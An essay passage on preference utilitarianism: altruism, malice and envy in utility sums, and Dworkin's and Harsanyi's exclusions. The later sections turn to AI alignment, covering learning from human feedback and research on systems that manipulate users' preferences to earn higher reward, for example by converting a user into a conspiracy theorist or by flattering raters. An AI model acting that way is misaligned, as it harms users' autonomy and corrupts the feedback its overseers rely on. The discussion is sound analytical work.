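Heathwood thinks no restriction is necessary. Overvold's argument works against theories that rank whole lives by which one a person prefers, but not against theories that add up satisfactions and frustrations, because people can prefer a life with a lower total.

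Suppose the father's early death would satisfy his desire about college, with a strength of 60, and frustrate other desires with a strength of 20, for a total of +40. If he lives, he will occasionally feel guilty, but will eventually get over it and have many more years of getting what he wants. That life might contain satisfactions of 400 and frustrations of 150, for a total of +250. He knows all this and still prefers to die for his sons, so he gives up 210 in net satisfaction.

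One might doubt that anybody could fully appreciate these totals and still prefer the lower one. Heathwood replies with a story about an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In the first, she enjoys a life of luxury while everyone else is miserable, and she no longer minds. In the second, everyone else flourishes, but she no longer cares about that, and she toils and hates it. She knows that the first life would satisfy her desires far better, but she cares about other people now, so she chooses the second.

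Sacrifices that are over in an evening are harder for the theory to explain. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. If she stays there all evening by choice, it may seem that she wants to be there more than anywhere else, and so gets more satisfaction there. Heathwood points out that this doesn't follow. What matters is how much she would have wanted the things that happened at the disco if she had gone. Once there, she might have loved the music and forgotten the soup kitchen. If she would instead have spent the whole night wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is no longer clear that she gave anything up by going there. (Heathwood's later theory suggests a simpler answer, because it counts only what appeals to people, and Alice may choose the soup kitchen without finding it appealing.)

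Heathwood shows that an unrestricted theory allows sacrifice, but the theory may still count too few acts as sacrifices. Suppose the father would never have gotten over his failure, and his frustration would have come to 500 instead of 150. His longer life would then total −100, and the theory would imply that dying was better for him. That is believable if he would have been wretched. But a desire can be frustrated without any feeling of frustration, and a father could care enormously about his sons' education and still be cheerful by temperament. It is odd to say that, because he loves his sons so much, he loses nothing by dying young.

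### Wanting something for one's own sake

Barrett avoids this result by proposing that something is good for a person to the extent that they want it for their own sake. Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds the person for whose sake one has the desire, and calls this person its target. In symbols, D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*) means that *A* desires *x* with strength *s* for the sake of *t*.

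There are reasons to accept this addition that have nothing to do with well-being. Imagine a woman who is up for an award and accuses her father of wanting her to win for his sake instead of hers. The accusation makes sense, even though the object and strength of his desire might be the same in both cases. A selfish father might want her to win only as a means to his own pride, but this kind of explanation fails in another case Barrett gives. When a friend's child is in danger, someone can want the child to be safe as an end in itself, whether for the child's sake, for the friend's sake, or for nobody's in particular.

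On this theory, Parfit does not benefit from the stranger's recovery, because he wants it for the stranger's sake. Overvold's father wants his sons to go to college mostly for their sake, so dying can be a great loss to him, however strong his desire is and however cheerful he would have been. The theory also explains why parents can benefit when things go well for their children. A parent who says, "Please wear a helmet for me," may mean that they want the child to be safe for the parent's sake as well as the child's.

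If someone wants a stranger to recover for the stranger's own sake, but feels no connection with them, it is hard to believe that the recovery would benefit the person who wants it. Barrett replies that the benefit becomes believable if we add a story that makes the desire understandable, such as an immediate sense of having met a kindred spirit. Without such a story, the desire is as pointless as wanting exactly 92 friends, and a theorist can treat it like any other pointless desire.

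The proposal may also look circular, because wanting something for someone's sake might just mean wanting it because it would be good for them. Barrett denies this. A parent can tell a grown child who is enjoying a life of debauchery, "I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." This seems coherent, and the parent is clearly not thinking of the child's well-being. But it also suggests that people can want something for their *own* sake without thinking it would make them better off, and Barrett has to say that getting it benefits them anyway.

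Barrett's theory also loses some of the measurability that attracted economists. The father who wants his daughter to win an award may behave the same way whether he wants it for his sake or hers. If he wants it partly for each, even he may be unable to say how much he wants it for her sake and how much for his own.

The theory also seems to treat kindness and cruelty differently. A kind person usually wants others to do well for their sake, whereas a bully who wants to see a victim cry probably wants this for his own sake. If so, the bully's success benefits him, but the stranger's recovery does not benefit Parfit. This may be right about well-being, but a utilitarian who adds up well-being in this sense will give weight to a good deal of malice while ignoring selfless concern.

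### How love and hatred affect the sum

Preference utilitarians who count every preference give weight to both altruistic and malicious ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) calls behaviour altruistic when it is motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake, and malicious when it expresses a desire to harm others simply for the sake of harming them. Russell (2019) represents both attitudes with a simple model in *Human Compatible*, a book about how machines could serve human preferences.

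Write *A* for Ann's own well-being, leaving aside her concern for Bob, and *B* for Bob's. Let *a* be how much Ann cares about Bob's well-being compared with her own, and *b* how much Bob cares about hers. Then

Ann's utility = *A* + *aB*

Bob's utility = *B* + *bA*

Sum = (1 + *b*)*A* + (1 + *a*)*B*.

The weight of Bob's well-being in the sum depends on how Ann feels about him. If she cares about him half as much as about herself and he doesn't care about her, then *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0, and the sum is *A* + 1.5*B*. Suppose there are thirteen loaves to divide and each person's well-being is the square root of the number of loaves they get, so that each extra loaf helps less than the one before. Because Ann cares about Bob and he doesn't care about her, the sum is highest when she gets four loaves and he gets nine, at 2 + 1.5 × 3 = 6.5.

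Russell notes that this might look unfair, but claims that in the model the nicer person would be at peace with the outcome and would even resist a transfer to themselves. This does not follow from the model. If one loaf went back to Ann, her utility would rise from 3.5 to about 3.65. However much she cares about Bob, she would gain from a small transfer, provided the best division leaves both of them with something. At that division, moving a tiny amount of bread from Bob to Ann barely changes the sum of their utilities. Bob is selfish and loses by it, so Ann must gain. Ann could therefore object to the division even after taking her love for Bob into account.

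With more people, someone's weight is 1 plus the total of everyone else's attitudes towards them. If Carla has ten relatives who each care about her at 0.2, her weight is 3. Dev has no family or friends, so his weight is 1. If a dose of medicine would raise Carla's well-being by 1 or Dev's by 2, giving it to Carla adds 3 to the sum and giving it to Dev adds only 2, so Dev goes without it because nobody cares about him.

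Hatred has the opposite effect. Suppose Bob has ten neighbours who each have an attitude of −0.2 towards him, and nobody else has any feelings about him. His weight is then 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1. Each unit of well-being he loses takes 1 from his own utility but adds 0.2 to each neighbour's, or 2 in all, so harming him increases the sum of utilities. This happens even though each neighbour cares five times as much about their own well-being as about Bob's misfortune.

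Discounting malice would not solve the problem. If we halve the neighbours' attitudes to −0.1, Bob's weight rises to 0, but another ten neighbours would bring it back down to −1. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, makes this point about a majority that wants to persecute a minority. However heavily we discount the majority's preference for persecution, a large enough majority will outweigh the victims, so ruling this out requires excluding such preferences completely.

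### Envy and the price of spite

Envy is probably more common than pure malice, and Russell observes that it has much the same mathematical form. Suppose Ann minds the gap between Bob's well-being and hers, so that her utility is *A* − *e*(*B* − *A*), where *e* is the strength of her envy. This equals (1 + *e*)*A* − *eB*. Like malice, her envy makes her better off when Bob does worse, even if nothing else in her life changes. If Ann is ahead of Bob, the same formula describes pride in being ahead.

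When everyone is equally sensitive to everyone else's position, these terms cancel out. If Bob is as sensitive to the gap as Ann is, the sum is *A* + *B*. Envy distorts the sum when it runs mainly in one direction, as when ten neighbours envy one rich man who never thinks about them. With *e* at 0.2, his weight in the sum is −1, as in the case of malice.

Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. When Sachs said he was sorry, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. The story may not be typical, but economists have found in experiments that some people will give up money to make others worse off.

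Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, a short essay on such findings, describes a game called Joy of Destruction. In a basic version, two players get $10 each, and each can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. The other player has done nothing to provoke this, and destroying their money brings no material gain. If we measure well-being in dollars, a player with an attitude of −0.2 would be indifferent, because losing $1 would cancel out the pleasure of seeing the other lose $5, and a more malicious player would pay.

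According to Edge, Sebastian Prediger and colleagues studied money burning among livestock herders in southern Namibia. About 40% of herders from areas with poor grazing land burned their partner's money, compared with about 23% from areas with good grazing land. The essay suggests that scarcity and competition make people more willing to harm each other. The results fit that explanation, but the herders were not randomly assigned to the two areas, which may differ in other ways. The choice also doesn't show whether a herder wanted his partner to suffer or just wanted to come out ahead, because in the basic version burning leaves a player with $9 and an unlucky partner with $5.

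That ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to exclude envy from the sum. Suppose Ann cares about Bob at 0.5 but also envies him at 0.25. Her utility is *A* + 0.5*B* − 0.25(*B* − *A*), or 1.25*A* + 0.25*B*. She makes the same choices as someone who cares about Bob at 0.2 and feels no envy, because both count his well-being at a fifth of their own. If we exclude envy, Ann's concern for Bob should count at 0.5 and the other person's at 0.2, but we cannot tell from their choices which person we are dealing with. Russell raises this difficulty and adds that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem, so excluding them could have unexpected effects.

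### Is it double counting?

Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He called someone's preference personal if it is about what that person does or gets, and external if it is about what other people do or get. He argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences.

Chang explains the distinction with Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may prefer this policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference. He may also prefer it because he despises black people, which is an external preference. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. If they count, a black applicant's chances depend on how much other people respect him, as well as on how many others want the place for themselves. The same objection applies to love, since Ann's love makes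 Bob's wish for bread count one and a half times instead of once.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences looks more like undercounting. Ann has a preference about Bob, and the sum counts it once, as hers. If two people want a river to be clean, its cleanliness gets twice the weight it would get if only one of them did, but nobody calls this double counting. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" convinces only people who already think that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he had used it "to summarize the argument, not to make it".

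Dworkin's main argument is about equality. Utilitarianism appeals to people because it gives everyone's preferences equal consideration. A Nazi prefers that the preferences of Jews count for less because they are Jews. A utilitarian has to believe the Nazi is wrong about this, so Dworkin argues that the utilitarian cannot treat this preference as neutrally as a preference for tea over coffee.

Chang doesn't think this follows. Someone can consistently think a political theory is false, try to persuade people to abandon it, and still believe its supporters' preferences count. But this leads to some strange policies. The utilitarian has to sacrifice some people's personal interests to implement a theory that the utilitarian considers false, just because it is popular.

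The argument also excludes some preferences it shouldn't and fails to exclude others it should. If the problem is that the Nazi's preference comes from a rival to utilitarianism, then preferences based on Rawls's theory of justice are excluded as well. But many preferences that favour one group over another do not come from any theory. Chang describes a white man who is glad when black people succeed but even gladder when white people do, simply because he identifies with white people more easily. He does not claim that white people matter more, so the argument does not exclude his preference.

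It is also hard to say which preferences are external. The entry *Preference* in the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy notes that critics have doubted whether external preferences can be clearly separated from others. Chang mentions people who recycle because they want to leave more for others. Dworkin's remarks suggest that he would exclude even preferences about one's own behaviour when they depend on moral views like this. A planner who ignored these people's satisfaction would see their recycling as wasted effort and have a reason to discourage it. Chang therefore suggests counting moral preferences about how to live one's own life and excluding only those about how others should live.

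### Harsanyi's exclusions

Harsanyi's first proposal was narrower than Dworkin's. In his chapter in Sen and Williams's collection, he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice but still counts people's greater concern for their families and friends.

He bases the exclusion on general goodwill towards other people, which he takes to be the foundation of utilitarianism. Goodwill gives us a reason to help someone get what they want, but it cannot oblige us to help them hurt a third person out of spite. On this view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". His wish to see someone suffer is excluded, while his wishes for food, rest and friendship still count like anyone else's.

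By 1988, according to Chang, Harsanyi had accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones. In the model, this sets *a* and *b* to zero, so everyone has a weight of 1 again. Dev then gets the medicine, and the neighbours' preferences about Bob no longer count against him.

But even this may leave some effects of hatred in the sum. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a prejudiced majority who find it very unpleasant just to know that a certain minority lives among them. Their distress is part of their own lives, so it could lower their own well-being as well as produce a preference about other people. If it does, removing the neighbours' attitudes to Bob from the model will not remove the distress they feel when they see him. Williams asked whether such distress should count at all, and suggested that a utilitarian might exclude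 any pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

The exclusion would then have to cover certain kinds of suffering as well as certain preferences, which is harder to accept. A father's grief when his daughter dies also depends on how he feels about someone else, and few people would want a utilitarian to ignore it. To count the grief and exclude the bigots' distress, we have to judge the attitudes these feelings come from.

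### Does exclusion give up the theory?

The philosopher Eric Rakowski argued that utilitarianism "forsakes its motivating idea" if it excludes external preferences. Sen describes a case in which a tax and an act of torture lead to the same utilities. In numbers that fit his description, one person starts with a utility of 4 and another with 10. A tax that helps the first at the second's expense could bring both to 8, and so could letting the first torture the second for pleasure. Someone who thinks only utilities matter has to say that the two outcomes are equally good. Anyone who prefers the tax because of where the utility comes from has given up that view.

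Chang accepts that a theory with exclusions is no longer utilitarian in this sense, but thinks that whether it abandons the motivating idea depends on what that idea was. If the idea was that morality consists of the rules self-interested people would choose without knowing who they were going to be, those people would have no reason to ignore sadistic pleasures, since they might turn out to be sadists. If the idea was that morality expresses equal concern for everyone, excluding contempt for others seems faithful to it.

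In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams also ask how far theorists can redefine utility and still call the result utilitarianism. They describe a position between counting every preference by its strength and excluding some preferences. On this view, nothing matters unless somebody wants it, but how much it matters doesn't depend only on how strongly people want it. A theorist could then give Ms B's wish to read a book more weight than Mr A's stronger wish that she not read it. The drawback is that value can drop suddenly. Reading the book could still matter a great deal if Ms B had almost no interest in it, but it would not matter at all if she had none.

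Hare, whose method requires people to take on everyone's preferences at full strength, preferred not to exclude any preferences. He thought that cases where the sum favours a sadist or a Nazi are too far-fetched to test a moral theory, because ordinary moral reactions evolved for ordinary life. In real cases, he argued, it is better to push institutions towards abandoning harmful pleasures and hope that the people who indulge in them will soon change. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart similarly thought that people find sadism repugnant because sadists, in the world as it is, always do harm.

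This reply has some force, because a utilitarian who only asked how to satisfy existing malice would miss better options. Suppose Bob's well-being is 10, but he contributes −10 to the sum while his ten neighbours hate him. Reducing his well-being to 0 would raise his contribution to 0, but persuading the neighbours to stop hating him would raise it to +10. If scarcity really did cause the herders' behaviour in Namibia, reducing poverty might have a similar effect.

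But the sum does not always favour reform. Making Bob so miserable that his well-being fell to −20 would contribute +20, which is better than reform by this measure. Chang also objects that Hare's reply makes the wrongness of persecution depend on whether the persecutors can change, when we would oppose persecution even if they could not. The problem also arises in realistic cases. Racist or xenophobic preferences might decide a close question about segregation or immigration, and whoever is deciding needs to know whether to count them now.

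### Can a utilitarian keep love and exclude hatred?

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended excluding some preferences, which he called "laundering" preferences. He proposed "input filters" that remove certain preferences before anyone adds them up. He argued that this does not require an outside standard of what is worth wanting, because the decision to add up people's preferences already affects which ones we can count. If we add them up because everyone deserves equal consideration, we have a reason to leave out preferences that deny some people this consideration.

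Starting from a similar idea, Dworkin argued that governments cannot filter votes by motive, because voters don't say whether they are voting for their own benefit or against someone else's. He thought rights to free expression and to choose one's sexual relationships can partly make up for this by taking away from the majority the decisions in which contempt is most likely to matter.

However, the appeal to equal consideration does not support excluding only malice. Carla's relatives also give her well-being more weight than Dev's, so equality seems to count against their love too. Completely impartial love would pass the test, but altruism can change the result only if it favours some people over others. If eleven people all cared about each other at 0.2, each person's well-being would have a weight of 3, and the sum would rank every outcome as it would if they were all selfish.

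Equality does not exclude all malice either. If the same eleven people all disliked each other at −0.2, each would have a weight of −1. They would all be equally placed, but the best policy would be to make everyone miserable.

Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill explains what is wrong with that policy, and it is also the better way to treat love and hatred differently. Goodwill towards Carla's relatives gives us a reason to want what they want for her, but we can feel goodwill towards Bob's neighbours without having any reason to hurt Bob. This is a moral assumption, since nothing in the neighbours' preferences requires us to start from goodwill. But it concerns why anyone should care what others want, and a utilitarian can accept it without listing things that are good for people. The drawback is that if we accept it and still count preferences that come from love, Dev does not get the medicine.

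Resentment is harder to deal with in this way. Suppose a landowner has seized a village's common pasture, and the villagers want him to lose everything he has. Harsanyi lists resentment, along with sadism, among the preferences to exclude. Excluding it would matter little to the villagers if they could still get the pasture back, because their wish to graze their animals there is a personal preference and still counts. But if the landowner has built on the pasture, they may be left with only the wish that he not get away with it. Many people would call this wish a demand for justice and give it some weight, while giving none to the similar wish of neighbours who hate Bob for his religion. Goodwill alone does not separate the two cases, because both groups want someone to suffer. To treat them differently, a utilitarian needs some standard of justice to decide which group has a legitimate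 grievance.

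## AI systems that learn from human preferences and alter them

In his model of love and envy, Russell takes people's preferences as given and asks how machines should add them up. Developers of AI systems first have to infer people's preferences from their choices, and the systems they build can then change those preferences.

### How choices become a target

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, which developers train on a very large body of text. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) outline the usual next steps in *Who's in Charge?*. People compare the model's responses and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these judgements, and use its predictions as scores when they train the assistant further. Many developers now also use material generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central.

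To turn choices into scores, developers have to assume something about how choices relate to preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the most common assumption is that people usually choose what they prefer but make more mistakes when the options are close. For two options, A and B,

*P*(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*U*(A) − *U*(B)])),

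where *U* is the person's score for each option and *β* measures how reliably they choose the better one. If *β* is 1 and A scores one point more than B, the person chooses A about 73% of the time. Developers reason in the opposite direction: if raters choose A 73% of the time, A must score about one point more.

This works only if the scores stay the same while people are answering. Suppose a user always prefers blunt answers in January and gentle ones in June. If developers pool equal numbers of choices from the two months, the formula implies that the user is indifferent, which was true in neither month.

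Even at a single moment, people's choices may not reflect what they say matters to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The ratings were linked to features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, at least as strongly as to rough measures of the seven qualities. A system trained on these ratings could learn to write at length for people who never asked for it, though longer answers may sometimes be better.

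### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable people's choices are on a moral question. They described two hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many dependent children they had and how many years of life they would gain. The main results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the details so that people would not recognise the repeats.

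On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the details were evenly balanced. Models fitted separately to each person's choices in each session agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

Suppose someone compares the same two patients ten times over several sessions, choosing patient A the first six times and patient B the last four. If the switch is just noise, the best estimate of their preference uses all ten answers and favours A. If they have changed their mind about what matters, the first six answers are out of date and a system should follow the last four.

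Some participants came to rely more heavily on the details they considered most important. They may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Choices alone often cannot show which of these happened, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons too.

They also argue that the instability is not just random noise, because people switched more often on comparisons they found difficult. This does not follow, since the formula above also predicts more switching when two options have nearly equal scores and people choose each about half the time. The growing disagreement between sessions is better evidence of real change, but the effect was modest.

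### When the system can change the target

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system that acts to earn a better rating, which the kidney study did not include. At each step, the model records the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, which scores every action the system might take. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the world, so they can change the function that scores its later actions.

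In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially has no wish to see them, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing, he goes back to his original state. He scores the system's actions as follows:

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
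| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system's objective is to maximise the total of Bob's scores, each given from the state he is in at that step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he disapproves only of the first exposure. Over *n* steps the totals are 10*n* and 100*n* − 200, so converting Bob earns the higher total whenever there are three or more steps. A system that finds the highest-scoring policy will then manipulate him without having been programmed to do so.

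The result depends on comparing the scores Bob gives in different states. If a converted Bob gave each further exposure only +5, the system would never do better by converting him. Pairwise choices don't provide this comparison. A system that counts clicks has a common scale, but there is little reason to think a click is worth the same to Bob in both states.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of a system's alignment with someone whose preferences can change. The table applies each definition to three steps with Bob.

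| Definition | Preferences that score each step | If Bob starts in his original state | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Show | Show |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Show | Show |
| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | Do nothing | Show |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Do nothing | Show once, then stop |
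| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, ignoring all later steps | Do nothing | Show |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have; none may rate the policy below doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

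Real-time reward resembles Bykvist's rule that each self should judge only its own life, and is close to what a recommender system maximises when trained to collect clicks over a long period. Final reward gives the system even more freedom, because the converted Bob also approves of the first exposure. Even with a single step, converting him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, since people judge a response after reading it. A system can therefore score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

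A system that optimizes initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his original state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, and if he happens to lose interest, it will convert him again. Such a system can also push people away from the preferences it is trying to satisfy. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He would never pursue it without encouragement, and he would dislike the life once he had it. The system gets him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however much he comes to hate it.

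Natural shifts reward lets preferences develop by counting those the person would have had without the system's influence. It closely resembles the version of the reactive view that ignores desires the choice itself creates. Natural shifts reward does not help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the system had left him alone. It also gives a system no credit for helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached unaided.

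The constrained version forbids any policy that changes how the person's preferences develop. This is too cautious for most purposes. A tutor who could never affect what a pupil cares about would have to leave out much of ordinary teaching, and in most of the paper's examples the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

A myopic system, which maximizes only its immediate reward, has no incentive to convert Bob for the sake of later scores. But some kinds of influence raise the immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets a good response today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow, and a myopic system will keep choosing it. A system with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account, but it would also have an incentive to use slower kinds of manipulation.

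The privileged reward approach includes the view that only informed and rational preferences count. It gives sensible results if developers choose the right preferences, but they have to make that choice themselves.

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to avoid such judgements. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. From these, the system must choose a policy that cannot be made better according to one set without being made worse according to another. Like the principle Bykvist calls Dominance, ParetoUD does not require comparing how strongly different selves feel. Its weakness is that any possible self, however unlikely or unpleasant, can rule out a policy.

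Another example suggests that no rule of this kind will always work. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is energised and approves. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the scores and how they change must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the other system to convert Bob.

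One could reply that the model leaves out people's preferences about which preferences to have. Bob may have such a preference, like the artist who wants to go on caring about art, and Diana may have hired a trainer because she wants to become more energetic. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express these preferences directly. Adding them would distinguish between many real cases, but not all, since a thorough conversion could change these preferences too.

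### Standards other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude, more radically, that preferences should not be the target of alignment at all. They dispute four assumptions, and think most work on AI alignment relies on some combination of them: that people act roughly to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

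They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, often while deciding. They add that some of these values may have no common measure. A person torn between honesty and kindness may have no settled way to weigh one against the other, but a reward function has to assign them relative weights. They also argue that satisfying someone's preferences is not a clear goal once those preferences change or differ between contexts.

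They propose that a system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. This works well in Bob's and Diana's cases, because urging reluctant clients to exercise is part of a trainer's job, whereas recommending videos does not normally include converting viewers to a new worldview. But existing systems may already have influenced the negotiators' own preferences. Specifying a role also may not settle the hard question, because people disagree about whether a good assistant would follow Alice's wishes from last month or her wishes today.

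In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value", which would record why people want things and how their values fit together. A preference ordering that puts career before relationships looks the same whether the person is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They argue that correcting the ordering does not avoid the problem, because someone must first decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition. Their alternative aims to separate values such as love and responsibility from passing fads and addictions. For example, an assistant might discover that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

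The richer record would help in cases like the kidney study, where the reasons for a change matter, but judgement would still be needed. The proposal relies on what most people would recognise as a legitimate value, much as Reichlin's list relies on what most people want and appreciate, and it may treat unusual people no better than the list does. Edelman and colleagues say that such models are still mostly theoretical.

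Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus on how people come to value things rather than on what they value. They describe layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values, all of which can change through interaction with technology. Since even asking people what they want can affect the answer, they think developers cannot avoid influencing preferences and should govern that influence. They want a person's values to develop coherently, with good information and within limits that guard against manipulation. They also want the person to approve of this development on reflection, but a successful manipulator can secure that approval too.

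### Assistants and changing social norms

Preferences also change because society does. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it as those values change. The user's values move partly towards whatever suits current social conditions and partly towards the assistant's estimate, which is always somewhat out of date.

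A stripped-down version shows the danger. Let social conditions shift by *v* at each step, and let *w* be how quickly users adapt to them, *λ* how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and *α* how strongly it influences the user. Once everything is changing at the same rate, the assistant's estimate lags behind the user's values by *v*/*λ*, and the user's values lag behind social conditions by

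*v*(1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w*.

If *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1, the user's lag is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.1 triples it to 0.3. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants tied too closely to people's past values may lock those values in, and that more adaptive ones would reduce the risk.

The model assumes that people do better the more closely their values fit their conditions. By that measure, Meena, whose village denies her an education, would benefit from learning not to want one. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary and say that they are not making ethical claims. Their result shows how assistants could slow changes in values but leaves open which changes are worth slowing.

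Some evidence suggests that current systems fall behind when their users' preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on the histories of 360 simulated users whose preferences changed over six months. All 25 were less accurate about preferences that had changed than about those that had not, and when they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference more often than chance would predict.

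### Do assistants change what people want?

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 American adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text based on the same three models' output. The researchers instructed the assistants not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. Even so, people who had talked to an assistant afterwards gave more weight to personal interests, especially success and status, than those who had read the text. The differences were small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had almost disappeared by the next task. So a conversation that seems neutral can affect the values people apply to a decision, but this experiment does not show a lasting change.

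Longer use may have more lasting effects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to personal conversations but hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal topics.

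Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with AI changed people's stated preferences. It does not show whether they then confided less in their friends. The change may also have come from learning what AI support is like. In related experiments by the same team, people who spent five minutes sharing an emotional experience with an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. On the corrected view, a preference based on this experience could be better than the one it replaced. A more worrying finding is that the people whose feelings the assistant validated most often were also more likely to choose AI afterwards. This was only a correlation, but if users also give validating responses higher ratings, training on those ratings would encourage more validation.

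Sharma and colleagues found signs of such a pattern in conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that might lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their value judgements or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that the assistant had written for them, and ratings given at the time would not have reflected that regret.

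Personalisation may matter less than expected. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an assistant on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect than the assistant's knowledge about them on how competent, useful and close it seemed to them, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

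These studies show that assistants can influence what people want, and that ratings can favour conversations with a potential for harm. None of them shows a system changing people's preferences, as in Bob's case, because the new ones are easier to satisfy. Whether training on ratings leads assistants to do this systematically is still an open question.

Some preferences also seem to be fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. Over the next two years, the share using language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when shown their 2023 statements, 92% of participants agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This figure may overstate the stability, because agreeing with one's own words is easier than writing them afresh. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have no settled views about AI.

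### Preferences as evidence

One can accept most of these criticisms and still think that developers should pay close attention to what people prefer. People's choices can be evidence of what is good for them, or of what a good assistant would do, without making it so, just as the watch in Enoch's comparison shows the time but doesn't determine it. A strict preference theorist would object that preferences make things good for people, but would still need to distinguish preferences from the choices and ratings that developers collect.

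The alternatives also depend on this evidence. People cannot negotiate standards for an assistant without saying what they want from it, and a model of someone's values must be based on what they say and do. Carroll and colleagues argue that nobody has a reliable way to discover a person's "true" reward function, if there is one, so developers will have to work with imperfect ones learned from people's responses. Without those responses, developers would have to rely on their own opinion of what is good for their users.

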